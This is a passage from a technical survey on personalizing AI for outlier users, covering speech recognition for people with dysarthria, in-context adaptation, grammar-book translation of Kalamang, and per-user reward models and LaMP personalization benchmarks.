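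The German speaker's results also depended heavily on the test. The 15.8% WER is for fairy tales read aloud, like the training material. On messages the speaker dictated in everyday life, the same model had a WER of 38.0%. With 22.5 hours of training speech, the rates were 10.7% for fairy tales and 16.1% for messages. Increasing the training speech to about 100 hours lowered the fairy-tale rate by only one more percentage point. But a model trained on all of the read speech, about 90 hours, had a WER of 7.8% on messages, about half the rate at 22.5 hours. The true figure may be a little higher, because the reference transcripts for the messages came from the speaker's own corrections in an app, and any error they overlooked would count as correct.

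For the Czech teenager, Nadrchal and colleagues used a small version of Whisper, with 74 million weights, so that it could transcribe conversation in near real time. The 43.3% is for scripted conversation. In the one spontaneous conversation they tested, the character error rate (CER) was 63.7%. Part of this error comes from the model's small size, since a version tuned on ordinary Czech still had a CER of 25.6% on informal speech from people without an impairment.

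Human listeners also found the teenager's speech very hard to understand. On 25 isolated clips of one to three words, four assistants who knew the speaker had an average CER of 70.8%, compared with 56.5% for the personal model. The best assistant had a CER of 42.3%, but had helped prepare the recordings and knew what to expect. Assistants can normally also watch the speaker's lips and ask the speaker to repeat words.

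No recordings of similar Czech speakers existed, so the team simulated them by slowing ordinary Czech speech to a quarter of its speed, replacing the voiced sound with noise and inserting pauses. Training on ordinary and altered Czech before the teenager's own recordings made no difference to scripted conversation, but it reduced the CER in the spontaneous conversation from 94.9% to 63.7%. A recognizer trained only on scripted speech apparently needs other people's speech to handle informal sentences, though a single conversation is weak evidence.

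### Whether better general models leave less to gain

If a better general model makes fewer errors for an outlier user, there are fewer left for personal tuning to remove. In three of these studies, researchers tuned Whisper models of different sizes on the same speech.

| Study | Whisper version | WER before | WER after | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giaimis and colleagues | Tiny | 68.8% | 53.8% | 15.0 | 22% |
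| Giaimis and colleagues | Base | 46.2% | 35.0% | 11.2 | 24% |
| Giaimis and colleagues | Small | 23.2% | 19.6% | 3.6 | 16% |
| Giaimis and colleagues | Medium | 12.2% | 10.4% | 1.8 | 15% |
| Raja and colleagues | Small | 70.9% | 36.5% | 34.4 | 48% |
| Raja and colleagues | Medium | 61.4% | 31.1% | 30.2 | 49% |
| Condado and Lobo | Medium | 49.2% | 17.0% | 32.2 | 65% |
| Condado and Lobo | Large-v3 | 30.4% | 12.4% | 18.0 | 59% |

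In every study, tuning reduced WER by fewer percentage points for larger models. The share of errors that tuning removed fell much less with model size, and in TORGO it did not fall at all. For the Italian speaker, using a larger model helped more than tuning a smaller one, with a WER of 12.2% for untuned Whisper medium and 19.6% for tuned Whisper small. For Condado, tuning helped more, and the tuned medium model made far fewer errors than the untuned large one.

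The Italian speaker's gains are also less certain than the others, because results on a single recording determined when training stopped. The gains were uneven too, as tuning Whisper medium left the WER at 31.4% for recordings shorter than 3.5 seconds. Short commands may therefore not have benefited, though only 21 recordings were that short.

Developers can also improve a general model by training it on other people's disordered speech, which changes the result much more. *On-Device Personalization* reports median error rates for the same 100 speakers with and without that training, before and after tuning on 50 of the speaker's own recordings. The relative error reductions below are calculated from those medians.

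| Severity | Trained on typical speech only | Also trained on disordered speech |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 23.2% → 5.8% (75% removed) | 8.4% → 5.4% (36% removed) |
| Moderate | 41.3% → 11.8% (71% removed) | 18.2% → 10.0% (45% removed) |
| Severe | 80.4% → 20.3% (75% removed) | 37.5% → 18.6% (50% removed) |

After the general model was trained on disordered speech, personal tuning gained only 3 points for mildly affected speakers but almost 19 for severely affected ones. Tuning gains less after this training because the model has already learned what the speaker has in common with many others.

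This recognizer dates from 2021, and the test used only home commands, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The pattern still suggests that mildly affected users will soon have little reason to record their speech for tuning, if they have any now. People with severe dysarthria will probably need personal tuning for longer. Even if a general model halved their errors, it would still get more than one word in three wrong.

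### Which weights to train

Whisper's encoder converts sound into a numerical description, and its decoder writes text based on that description and the words it has already written. Dysarthria changes how words sound, so most of the adjustment should be in the encoder.

The table compares training one part or both. The figures are WERs, except for Muller and colleagues, whose main measure was CER.

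| Study and Whisper version | Weights trained | Untuned | Decoder only | Encoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raja and colleagues, small | All | 70.9% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 36.6% |
| Raja and colleagues, medium | All | 61.4% | 50.3% | 31.1% | 33.9% |
| Giaimis and colleagues, tiny | LoRA | 68.8% | 68.1% | 60.3% | 53.8% |
| Giaimis and colleagues, medium | LoRA | 12.2% | 12.8% | 12.7% | 10.4% |
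| Muller and colleagues, large-v3 | LoRA | 29.5% | 24.2% | Not tested | 14.1% |
| Muller and colleagues, large-v3 | All | 29.5% | 23.0% | Not tested | 11.4% |

Training the decoder alone worked badly in all three studies. Training it together with the encoder brought no benefit on TORGO, but it helped the Italian speaker at every model size.

The number of trainable weights may explain the difference. Raja and colleagues trained every weight in the encoder, which gave it ample capacity to adapt. A decoder trained on a few hundred prompts can also memorize them. In their group models, whose training data repeated prompts across speakers, adding the decoder raised the WER from 49.3% to 58.2%. Giaimis and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, so including the decoder gave the model more capacity to adapt with less risk of memorization. Language could also matter, because Whisper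 is probably better at English than Italian, which would leave its decoder more to learn from an Italian speaker.

Results also conflict on whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's weights. For the German speaker, LoRA gave error rates 15% to 39% higher than full fine-tuning on the same recordings. Huber and colleagues suggest that a small set of added weights cannot capture speech so different from the original training data.

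Muller and colleagues found, more specifically, that most of full tuning's advantage came from changing layers that LoRA usually leaves unchanged. LoRA in the attention layers alone gave a CER of 13.9%, compared with 11.4% for full tuning. Adding LoRA to the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the sequence separately, lowered the CER to 12.1%. The remaining gap of 0.7 points is not much larger than the variation between training runs. None of the six LoRA variants they tried was reliably better than the original.

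Condado and Lobo chose LoRA partly because full tuning can overfit when a speaker has only a few hours of recordings. However, full tuning was more accurate for the Hungarian speaker with 33 minutes of speech and the German speaker with 1.4 hours. Storage is a stronger reason to use LoRA. The version with feed-forward layers takes 115 megabytes per person, while a complete copy of the model takes about 3,100. The difference matters to a provider with thousands of users, but hardly to someone making one model at home.

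### The work of recording

Recording takes much longer than the resulting speech lasts. Tobin and Tomanek cite a report that Euphonia participants needed four to seven hours to record 1,500 phrases, which amount to about two hours of speech. Participants have to start and stop a recording for each phrase, and many people with dysarthria also have difficulty using their hands. The German speaker needed long breaks and said the work would have been impossible without a tool for recording at home, unsupervised.

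Boredom is also a problem. The Czech teenager said of the reading sessions, "It's a drag. I constantly feel such powerlessness and a sense of futility." Nadrchal and colleagues replaced most of them with scripted conversations. A language model wrote dialogues on topics the speaker liked, and a synthetic voice read them aloud, pausing after each of the speaker's lines so the speaker could repeat it. These sessions produced 420 words on average, compared with 230 for reading.

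A longer session helps much more than a short one. Five minutes of recordings reduced the Hungarian speaker's CER from 29.5% to 22.5%, ten minutes to 18.9% and thirty minutes to 14.2%. The first five minutes gave less than half of the improvement, a smaller share than in the early Euphonia study. That study also included people with milder dysarthria, who need less recorded speech.

Speakers can also supply training data by using the recognizer and correcting its mistakes. The German speaker added 8.8 hours this way. In simulations with Euphonia recordings, *On-Device Personalization* retrained the model after every five phrases, so the model improved while the person was still recording. This left 27% fewer errors to correct than training once at the end.

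Another way to spare the speaker would be to correct the transcripts automatically. Ding, Wu and Luo (2026), in *Patient-Specific Residual-Error Modeling in Personalized Mandarin Dysarthric ASR*, tuned a recognizer to each of eight Mandarin speakers with 100 recordings and studied the errors that remained. For seven of the eight, the errors still followed patterns particular to the speaker. The researchers then trained a correction model to recognize one speaker's typical errors and tested it on 2,000 texts with artificial errors. It completely repaired 48 texts, compared with 10 for a model trained on other people's errors. But it also changed so many correct characters that total errors rose from 3,031 to 3,062.

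### Speech that changes

A personal model fits its user's voice at the time of recording, but a progressive disease such as ALS may soon change that voice. Tomanek, Seaver and colleagues followed four people with ALS as their speech declined (*An analysis of degenerating speech due to progressive dysarthria on ASR performance*, 2022). One went from mild to profound impairment in about a year, and another from moderate impairment to almost no usable speech in about six months.

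Personal models trained on four speakers' earliest recordings became steadily less accurate. For one speaker, the outdated personal model ended up slightly worse than a model tuned on about 1,200 other people with impaired speech. The researchers chose these four because their speech had clearly declined, so the study doesn't show how often this happens.

For the two people with enough data, the researchers compared schedules for making a fixed number of recordings. One was to make them all at the start, and another was to make half at the start and half in the last stage of the disease, then train on only the later half. The second gave a WER between 7 and 25 points lower for one person and between 9 and 13 points lower for the other (95% confidence intervals), despite using half as many training recordings. Training on both halves was at least as good as training on the later half alone.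 Early recordings are therefore worth keeping, but even a large stock of them prepares a recognizer poorly for later stages, so people need to make new recordings when speaking is hardest.

### Health data and training on a phone

Recordings of impaired speech contain information about the speaker's health. Condado and Lobo point out that European data protection law sets stricter rules for health data, and that someone with typical speech can use a recognizer without sharing any. The trained weights may need protection too. The Hungarian speaker's agreement with the researchers restricts access to the personal models as well as the recordings.

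The privacy of a personal recognizer depends on where it runs. The German speaker's app sends audio to a cloud server because its model is too large to run quickly on a phone. Condado's app sends audio over an encrypted connection to a computer he owns. On a local network, the reply takes 1.85 seconds on average.

*On-Device Personalization* went further and trained the model on the phone itself. To save memory, the researchers updated only three layers of the encoder, which made the median WER 14% higher than updating five. A Pixel 3 phone needed four to five minutes of training after every five phrases, during which its owner could not use it. The one person who tried this, a deaf speaker with severely impaired speech, finished 50 phrases in under an hour. Transcript accuracy rose from 48% to 63%, which is still poor. In simulations with 100 speakers, the same method reduced the median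 WER from 15.4% to 9.7%.

### Replacing the general model

Personal weights work only with the model they were trained on, so each new general model has to be tuned again. Tuning takes little computing. For the Hungarian speaker, LoRA training took about seven minutes on a small specialized computer. The recordings are harder to obtain, so they are worth keeping. In the on-device method, the phone deletes each batch of audio after training, which protects the user's privacy but leaves no recordings for tuning the next model.

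Training settings do not always transfer between models either. The LoRA settings that halved Whisper's CER for the Hungarian speaker raised the CER of a multilingual version of Parakeet from 50.6% to 69.1%. NVIDIA's Canary got stuck repeating phrases, and its CER reached 191%. A larger version of Parakeet had won the 2025 challenge on impaired English speech, so the poor results probably come from the language or the settings, which Muller and colleagues did not adjust for each model.

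A newer model can also be a worse starting point. When fine-tuned on all the German speaker's recordings, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, released in 2026, had a WER of 14% to 16%, compared with 9.7% for the older Whisper. Anyone who depends on a personal model is therefore safer keeping the old version until a new one makes fewer errors on recordings that neither was trained on.

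## General models that adapt from a few examples

In-context personalization avoids retuning every personal model whenever the general model changes. In speech recognition, each request contains a few of the user's recordings with correct transcripts, followed by the new recording to transcribe.

Some general models can already adapt from a few examples without special training, though not reliably. In *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal up to 12 transcribed examples of English read aloud in various accents. Twelve examples, or about 50 seconds of speech, lowered the word error rate (WER) by an average of 1.2 percentage points, a relative reduction of 19.7%. About half of that improvement came from one speaker, whose WER fell from 63.9% to 41.0%. A single example often made recognition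 worse. In a collection of non-native speakers, one example raised the WER from 6.5% to 10.5%, and with twelve it was 6.2%, only slightly better than with none. Roll and colleagues suggest that the model has to adapt to the unfamiliar format of the request before it can adapt to the voice.

### Training a model to use examples

Meta-training teaches a model to adapt from whatever examples it receives. Each training item comes from one speaker. It contains, for instance, ten recordings with their transcripts and an eleventh recording without one. The model predicts the missing transcript, and the training program computes the loss on that transcript alone:

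loss = −log P(t | a, a₁, t₁, …, a₁₀, t₁₀).

Here a is the new recording, t is its correct transcript, and the numbered symbols are the example recordings and their transcripts. The program adjusts the weights to lower this loss, then moves on to another item, usually from a different speaker. Because the speakers keep changing, memorizing one voice does not help. The model does better if it learns to use the ten examples to interpret a new voice. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a new user only has to supply examples.

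The earlier paper *Improved End-to-End Dysarthric Speech Recognition via Meta-learning Based Model Re-initialization* (2020) used meta-training for a different purpose, to find good starting weights for a dysarthric speech recognizer, so adapting the recognizer still meant changing its weights.

### Results on dysarthric speech

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) applied meta-training to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *State-of-the-Art Dysarthric Speech Recognition with MetaICL for On-the-Fly Personalization*. They froze the part that converts audio into tokens and trained only the language model. The recordings came from Project Euphonia and, in the final version, also from the Speech Accessibility Project. No speaker or phrase appeared in both training and testing. The table shows the WER on Euphonia speakers by the number of examples in the input.

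| Training | No examples | 5 | 10 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on dysarthric speech | 35.8% | 31.7% | 29.1% | 26.8% |
| 200,000 items without examples | 17.1% | 16.0% | 19.1% | 12.6% |
| 20,000 items with ten examples each | 24.4% | 11.9% | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| 20,000 items of each kind | 17.1% | 13.6% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| Both kinds, from both projects | 16.3% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 9.5% |

The model that trained without examples used them erratically, and did worse with ten than with five. The model that always had examples in training did poorly without them, which would be a problem for a new user who has recorded nothing. Training on a mix of items with and without examples solved both problems. In the final model, 19 examples removed 42% of the errors, and the first five accounted for most of that improvement.

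Meta-training also needed little data. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training items, the first 1,000 or so produced roughly 70% or more of the total improvement.

To check whether the model was adapting to the speaker, Agarwal and colleagues gave it five examples from somebody else. The WER was 18.8%, compared with 11.3% for five examples from the right person and 16.3% for none. The examples must therefore do more than show the model what a transcript looks like, though they may convey things besides the voice, such as the speaker's microphone and room. On a shared device, using the wrong person's examples could be worse than using none.

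Roll and colleagues got a different result for accents. With four to six examples, recordings of the same speaker gave a WER of 4.5%, and recordings of another speaker with the same accent gave 5.6%. With ten to twelve, the other speaker's recordings gave a slightly lower WER, 4.3% against 4.5%. People who share an accent probably sound more alike than people with dysarthria do, so another speaker's examples are more useful. Gemini's meta-training may also have made it rely more heavily on the examples, which would make the wrong ones more harmful.

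### Less help for severe dysarthria

Agarwal and colleagues compared their model, using 19 examples, with the general model that Tobin and colleagues had trained on disordered speech.

| Severity | Earlier general model | Gemini with 19 examples | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 7.3% | 4.2% | 42% |
| Moderate | 19.6% | 11.2% | 43% |
| Severe | 31.3% | 26.7% | 15% |

Severely affected speakers had the smallest proportional gains, and the model still got more than a quarter of their words wrong. The figures do not isolate the effect of the examples, because the two systems also differ in size, design and training data. The test recordings probably differ too, since Tobin and colleagues tested on 199 speakers, while the full Euphonia test set in the later study has more than 350.

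Changing the weights appears to help severe speakers more than mild ones. In Google's on-device experiments, tuning a general model already trained on disordered speech removed a larger share of severe speakers' errors. One possible reason these results differ from those of Agarwal and colleagues is that the latter froze the audio part of Gemini. If that part discards distinctions that matter in very unclear speech, no number of examples can restore them. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the finding from the last section that personal tuning works mainly by changing the encoder.

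### Comparison with personal models

On a subset of Euphonia recordings chosen for comparison with earlier work, Gemini with 19 examples had a WER of 13.9%. Agarwal and colleagues compared this with the 11.3% that Tobin and colleagues reported for personal models, but the two studies scored different sets of recordings, one with 1,740 and the other with 1,134. The choice of recordings greatly affects WER, since Gemini, also with 19 examples, had a WER of 9.5% on the full test set. The 2.6-point difference is therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

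The systems also differ in their data and recognizers. The personal models had far more speech from each person than 19 recordings, but they were at a disadvantage because their recognizer was small and older.

On the Speech Accessibility Project's first test set, Gemini with ten examples had a WER of 5.3%, compared with 8% for personal models. But Gemini was already ahead without any examples, at 7.5%. On the second test set, Gemini with ten examples had a WER of 10.1%, no better than the 10.0% of a version of Whisper that used none. The winner of the project's 2025 challenge also reached 8.11% without examples from the test speakers, though perhaps on a different selection of recordings.

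A fair test would compare tuning Gemini's weights on a person's 19 recordings with putting the same recordings in the input. Neither study did this. The evidence so far supports putting examples in the input as a good choice for people with mild or moderate dysarthria who have recorded only a minute or two of speech. It does not show that examples can replace personal tuning for people with severe dysarthria.

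### Transcribing a language the model never trained on

The same kind of training works for languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Meta's speech recognizer whose training items each contain several transcribed recordings in one language and a new recording to transcribe. The researchers tested it on 32 languages excluded from training. With ten examples, its average character error rate (CER) was 14.4%. Without examples, the average was 31.0% for a model of similar design and 26.3% for one that converts sound to text directly.

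German, one of the excluded languages, shows how examples help. For "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"), the model without examples wrote "vas komt als nekstes", a reasonable guess at the sounds but with the wrong spelling. With examples, it wrote "was komt als nächstes", which is only missing an "m".

For languages that were in training, the ability raised the CER from 2.9% to 4.3% on Meta's largest collection of languages but lowered it from 15.5% to 10.3% on Common Voice, because the examples there indicated which script to use. Meta released the version that uses examples as a separate model, so speakers of supported languages can avoid the increase in errors. As in personal speech recognition, the encoder had to change during training. With five examples, one version had a CER of 19.3% on the excluded languages when the encoder was trainable and 26.5% when it was frozen.

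A community with more than a handful of recordings may still do better by fine-tuning. Zolkepli's best fine-tuned recognizer reached 11.7% on twelve unsupported languages, but the comparison is only approximate because the languages and recordings were different.

### Choosing which examples to use

Examples help more when they resemble the new sentence. When Agarwal and colleagues chose the five examples whose wording was closest to what the person was about to say, the WER fell to 9.9%, from 11.3% with random ones. That was almost as low as with 19 random examples. This method needs the correct transcript in advance, so it shows only what good selection could achieve. Choosing varied examples (11.0%) or the recordings the model had found hardest (11.4%) worked about as well as choosing at random.

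Keren and colleagues tested a practical method that uses only the audio of a new recording to find examples with a similar meaning. On one collection, it lowered the character error rate (CER) from 17.9% to 15.9%.

In another test, all five examples were copies of the recording the model had to transcribe, with the correct transcript attached. The model still got between 9.8% and 16.4% of characters wrong, depending on the collection. It evidently combines the examples with spelling patterns it learned in training instead of copying them, which limits how far even perfect examples can correct it.

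### Learning to translate from a grammar book

Linguists have written grammars and dictionaries for more than half of the world's languages, including many with almost no text online. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues reported that a language model could translate between English and Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that was absent from its training data, when given a grammar book in its input. If models can learn languages this way, thousands of communities already have suitable material.

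Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which parts of the book were responsible. They separated its translated sentences and words from its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a translation matches a reference translation in characters and words.

| Material in the input | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
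|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A few examples for each word in the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book when translating into English. The book scored 3.6 points higher when translating into Kalamang, but most of that gap disappeared when the examples were tidied and given word-by-word glosses, which raised their score to 33.7. Across all the inputs tested, scores closely followed the share of test words that appeared somewhere in the input, so the book's explanations probably helped mainly by containing more Kalamang words. A short, well-chosen set of examples did better than the entire book at translating into Kalamang, at less than a hundredth of the length.

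Later work mostly supports this conclusion. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) describes a study in which added grammatical information did not improve translation, and asking the model to reason step by step made it worse. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) uses invented languages with exact rules to avoid the difficulty of separating grammar from vocabulary. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammars and sentences grew longer. The most common errors were recalling the wrong word, inventing one, or leaving one untranslated.

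*Speaking of Language* (2026) acknowledges the doubts but is more hopeful, reporting that a dictionary combined with a grammar book gives almost usable translations into English from languages such as Chuvash, Dogri and Kalamang. This does not contradict Aycock and colleagues, since a dictionary also supplies vocabulary. They found that grammatical information does help with some other tasks. Adding a summary of Kalamang's grammatical features to the examples improved Gemini's accuracy by up to 3% when it had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one.

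A community that wants translation should therefore prioritize translated sentences over written explanations. Those sentences can also train a specialized model. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model with 1.3 billion weights on about 1,200 sentences from the book, which took an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, level with Gemini when given the whole book, but only 28.6 translating into English.

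### Adapting without transcripts

Someone has to write or check the transcript of each example. Test-time adaptation avoids this by adjusting some of the recognizer's weights using only the user's speech.

In *Structured Speaker-Deficiency Adaptation of Foundation Models for Dysarthric and Elderly Speech Recognition*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2024) had a recognizer transcribe each speaker's recordings, then trained small sets of added weights as if those transcripts were correct. On UASpeech, a collection of single words spoken by 16 people with dysarthria, this adaptation alone lowered the word error rate (WER) from 27.7% to 26.5%. When they also used similar added weights during the original training, the WER fell to 24.7%. The recognizer had already trained on other recordings of all 16 people, so new users might gain less. On interviews with older people who were not in the training data,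 the full method lowered the WER from 21.6% to 20.1%.

The method helps least where the recognizer's own transcripts are worst. For the least intelligible speakers, the WER fell only from 59.5% to 57.4%. With correct transcripts, the overall WER would have been 15.2%, but that is a best case because the recognizer would have trained on the correct transcripts of its test recordings.

Another approach adjusts the weights to make the recognizer more confident in its output. *Advancing Sentence-Level Dysarthric Audio-Visual Speech Recognition via Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight Mandarin speakers, using both sound and video of the lips. The system adjusted the weights up to ten times per utterance, then restored the original ones. In the model that responded best, the character error rate fell for every speaker, in one case from 58.9% to 47.1%. The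 two largest drops were from 139.3% to 97.9% and from 146.5% to 99.6%, but those transcripts, though shorter, were still useless. Even the best results for each speaker had error rates ranging from 47% to 98%. Providing a few transcribed examples is well worth the effort for anyone who can, because a recognizer can become more confident without becoming correct.

### Costs compared with personal weights

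One reason Agarwal and colleagues give for using examples is the burden of training and storing weights for each user. Storage alone is a weak reason, because the weights can take less space than the recordings. Nineteen five-second recordings take about 3 megabytes uncompressed. The Hungarian speaker's added weights in the last section took 115 megabytes, but Hu and colleagues used only about half a million per speaker, which take roughly 1 megabyte. It is harder for a provider to train thousands of personal models, check that each one works, and load the right one when its user speaks.

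Including examples adds computation every time somebody uses the model. If all the recordings are about the same length, a request with 19 examples contains twenty times as much audio as one without. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but do not measure it. A provider can reduce it by keeping the processed examples between requests, but then has to store them for each user. Test-time adaptation also requires a lot of computation, because the recognizer has to train while the user waits. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), most such methods for speech need a lot of memory, though a newer one adjusts only a few added inputs and needs much less.

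Personal weights are better suited to users with a lot of recorded speech. In Agarwal and colleagues' final model, going from 10 to 19 examples lowered WER by only 0.7 points. The German speaker studied by Huber and colleagues read 22,572 utterances for training, far too many to send with every message.

Neither method is clearly more private. A cloud service that adapts from examples has to receive or keep the user's voice recordings and transcripts for as long as it adapts to that user. A provider can delete the recordings once it has trained personal weights, but the weights may still reveal something about the speaker.

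Examples are much easier to inspect and correct than personal weights. A user can play each recording, fix a wrong transcript or remove a recording made on a bad day, and the change takes effect with the next request. Someone whose speech is changing can replace old examples with new ones without retraining a model. If a bad recording has influenced personal weights, the provider has to train them again without it or discard them all. However, deleting an example from the input does not remove copies from the provider's logs or undo any training of the general model that used the recording.

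## Language models that learn one person's preferences

A single reward model trained on everyone's choices poorly serves a user who wants short, blunt answers. To do better, an assistant needs information about that user, which can come from their past choices, their writing or a direct instruction.

### How pooling favours the common taste

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

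P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A, and a gap of +2.20 means 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With only two answers, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of choices that went to A.

Suppose 90% of users choose a warm draft over a blunt one nine times in ten, and the other 10% choose the warm draft one time in ten. Overall, users choose the warm draft 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

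| Users | Share of users | How often they choose A | Reward gap, r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 90% | +2.20 |
| Minority | 10% | 10% | −2.20 |
| Everyone, pooled | 100% | 82% | +1.52 |

The pooled gap predicts the average choice correctly but has the wrong sign for the minority. An assistant that maximizes the pooled reward therefore always gives minority users the draft they would reject nine times out of ten.

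With three or more answers, the pooled scores may not follow the majority either. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training on people with different tastes ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70% and it comes first, although most people prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that this kind of averaging can dilute what a large group strongly wants as well as smooth away rare preferences.

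Anonymous choices also don't show that a minority exists. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), choices between pairs of answers cannot reveal hidden types of people, though rankings of three or more answers can. The 82% in the example could just as well come from a population in which everyone chooses A 82% of the time. Knowing who made each choice helps distinguish the two cases. If everyone judged two similar pairs, 9% of people in the mixed population would choose the blunt draft both times, compared with about 3% in the uniform one. Personalization therefore needs several data points from the same person.

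### Ways to make the answer depend on the user

Retrieval changes only the model's input. For each request, a search tool finds a few of the user's most relevant past texts and adds them to the prompt, sometimes with a summary of the user's history.

A provider can instead train an adapter, a small set of LoRA weights, for each user. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) introduced a version in which developers first train a shared adapter on other people's data for the task, then a private one on the user's own history. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) proposes replacing this per-user training with a network, trained on many users, that reads a new user's profile and produces the adapter's weights.

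Developers can personalize the reward model when the data are choices between answers. One design adds an input vector, a list of numbers that represents the user, so the same answer can score differently for different people. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that learns a vector for each user and a generic one for everybody, and trains on a weighted mix of the losses from both. Other versions compute the vector from a person's past choices, so they can serve people who were not in the training data.

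Another design learns a few reward components that all users share and gives each user a separate set of weights on them:

r(user, answer) = w₁ × component₁(answer) + w₂ × component₂(answer) + …

Suppose one component of a reward model measures warmth and the other measures brevity. A warm draft scores 3 on warmth and 1 on brevity, and a blunt draft scores 1 and 3. For a user with weights of 1.3 on warmth and 0.2 on brevity, the warm draft's reward is 2.20 higher. Swapping the weights makes the blunt draft's reward 2.20 higher. Representing a new user then takes only two numbers instead of a whole reward model. Real components are learned in training and may not match any quality that has a name.

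A reward model only scores answers. To use the scores, the provider can have the assistant write several drafts and send the one with the highest personal score, or it can train the assistant on the scores.

Developers can also give more weight in training to people whose choices the model predicts badly, a form of the worst-group training described earlier. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) combine this with shared components and train the starting weights so that a single small update on a new user's choices works well.

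### Why outlier users have to supply more choices

Suppose a system already knows about the two types of user in the example and has to work out which one a new user is. Before the user makes any choices, the probability that they belong to the majority is 90%. If they pick the warm draft once, that probability rises to 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%.

A user who picks the blunt draft once has a 50% chance of belonging to the minority, because majority users sometimes pick it too. The probability rises to 90% after two blunt choices and 98.8% after three. The system needs three consistent choices to classify a minority user as reliably as it classifies a typical user after one.

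Real tastes vary in more than one way, so a model needs more examples to learn them. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), simulated users had preferences built from 13 features. A single choice let the model predict a user's other choices better than chance, but ten or more worked significantly better, because many combinations of features can explain one or two choices. However, *LoRe* (2025) reports that two methods that represent users as vectors hardly improved when new users supplied more examples.

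### Retrieval and adapters on LaMP

The main benchmark for learning from a person's own texts is LaMP, short for Language Model Personalization. Its tasks include tagging films as the user would, predicting the user's star rating from a review, and writing the user's headlines, paper titles and email subject lines. The usual score for the writing tasks is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between the output and what the user wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1.

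Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, ran the most direct comparison on all seven tasks. They used FlanT5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights, and trained 37,560 adapters, which filled about 18 terabytes. The experiments took more than 10,000 hours of processor time. Adapters improved scores by 1.07% on average, retrieving four past texts by 14.92%, and both together by 15.98%.

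The 14.92% comes from the best of four retrieval methods, which picks a search tool for each request. The average gain with plain keyword search, calculated from the published scores, is about 8%, still far more than with adapters.

Two years later, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* With Llama 2 7B, private adapters beat retrieval on five of six tasks. The table shows the five tasks that both studies used. Film tagging is scored by percentage correct, star ratings by average error in stars (lower is better), and the other tasks by ROUGE-1.

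| Task | Salemi and Zamani: no personal data | Retrieval | Adapter | Sui and colleagues: no personal data | Retrieval | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags | 35.9% | 43.0% | 36.0% | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% |
| Star ratings | 0.308 | 0.264 | 0.301 | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 |
| Headlines | 0.176 | 0.203 | 0.178 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 |
| Paper titles | 0.478 | 0.480 | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 |
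| Tweets | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.449 | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 |

The choice of users probably explains part of the disagreement. Sui and colleagues used the test procedure from the 2024 paper on private adapters, which picked the 100 people with the longest histories. Salemi and Zamani tested far more people and found that adapters tended to help more as a user's history grew. Retrieval tended to help less, perhaps because relevant texts become harder to find.

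The studies also differ in their starting points. To protect privacy, Salemi and Zamani trained each adapter on one user's data alone. The adapters in the later study started from a model already trained on the task with other people's data, which is the better order under the statistical model described earlier in this report. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

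The range of subjects in a user's history matters as well as its length. In *Fast and Accurate*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped users by how closely their past texts cluster around one or a few subjects. For users with scattered histories, adapters did noticeably worse than retrieval, and using both did no better than retrieval alone. For users with concentrated histories, adapters caught up with retrieval. Looking up the relevant past texts therefore works better than training on all of them for a person whose habits are hard to summarize.

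Retrieving four past texts more than doubled the response time compared with using an adapter alone, mostly because the model had to process a longer input. Yang and colleagues built a system that trains an adapter on the concentrated part of a user's history and searches the rest only when a request falls outside that part. It matched or beat the alternatives in quality and responded 14% to 47% faster than the best of them.

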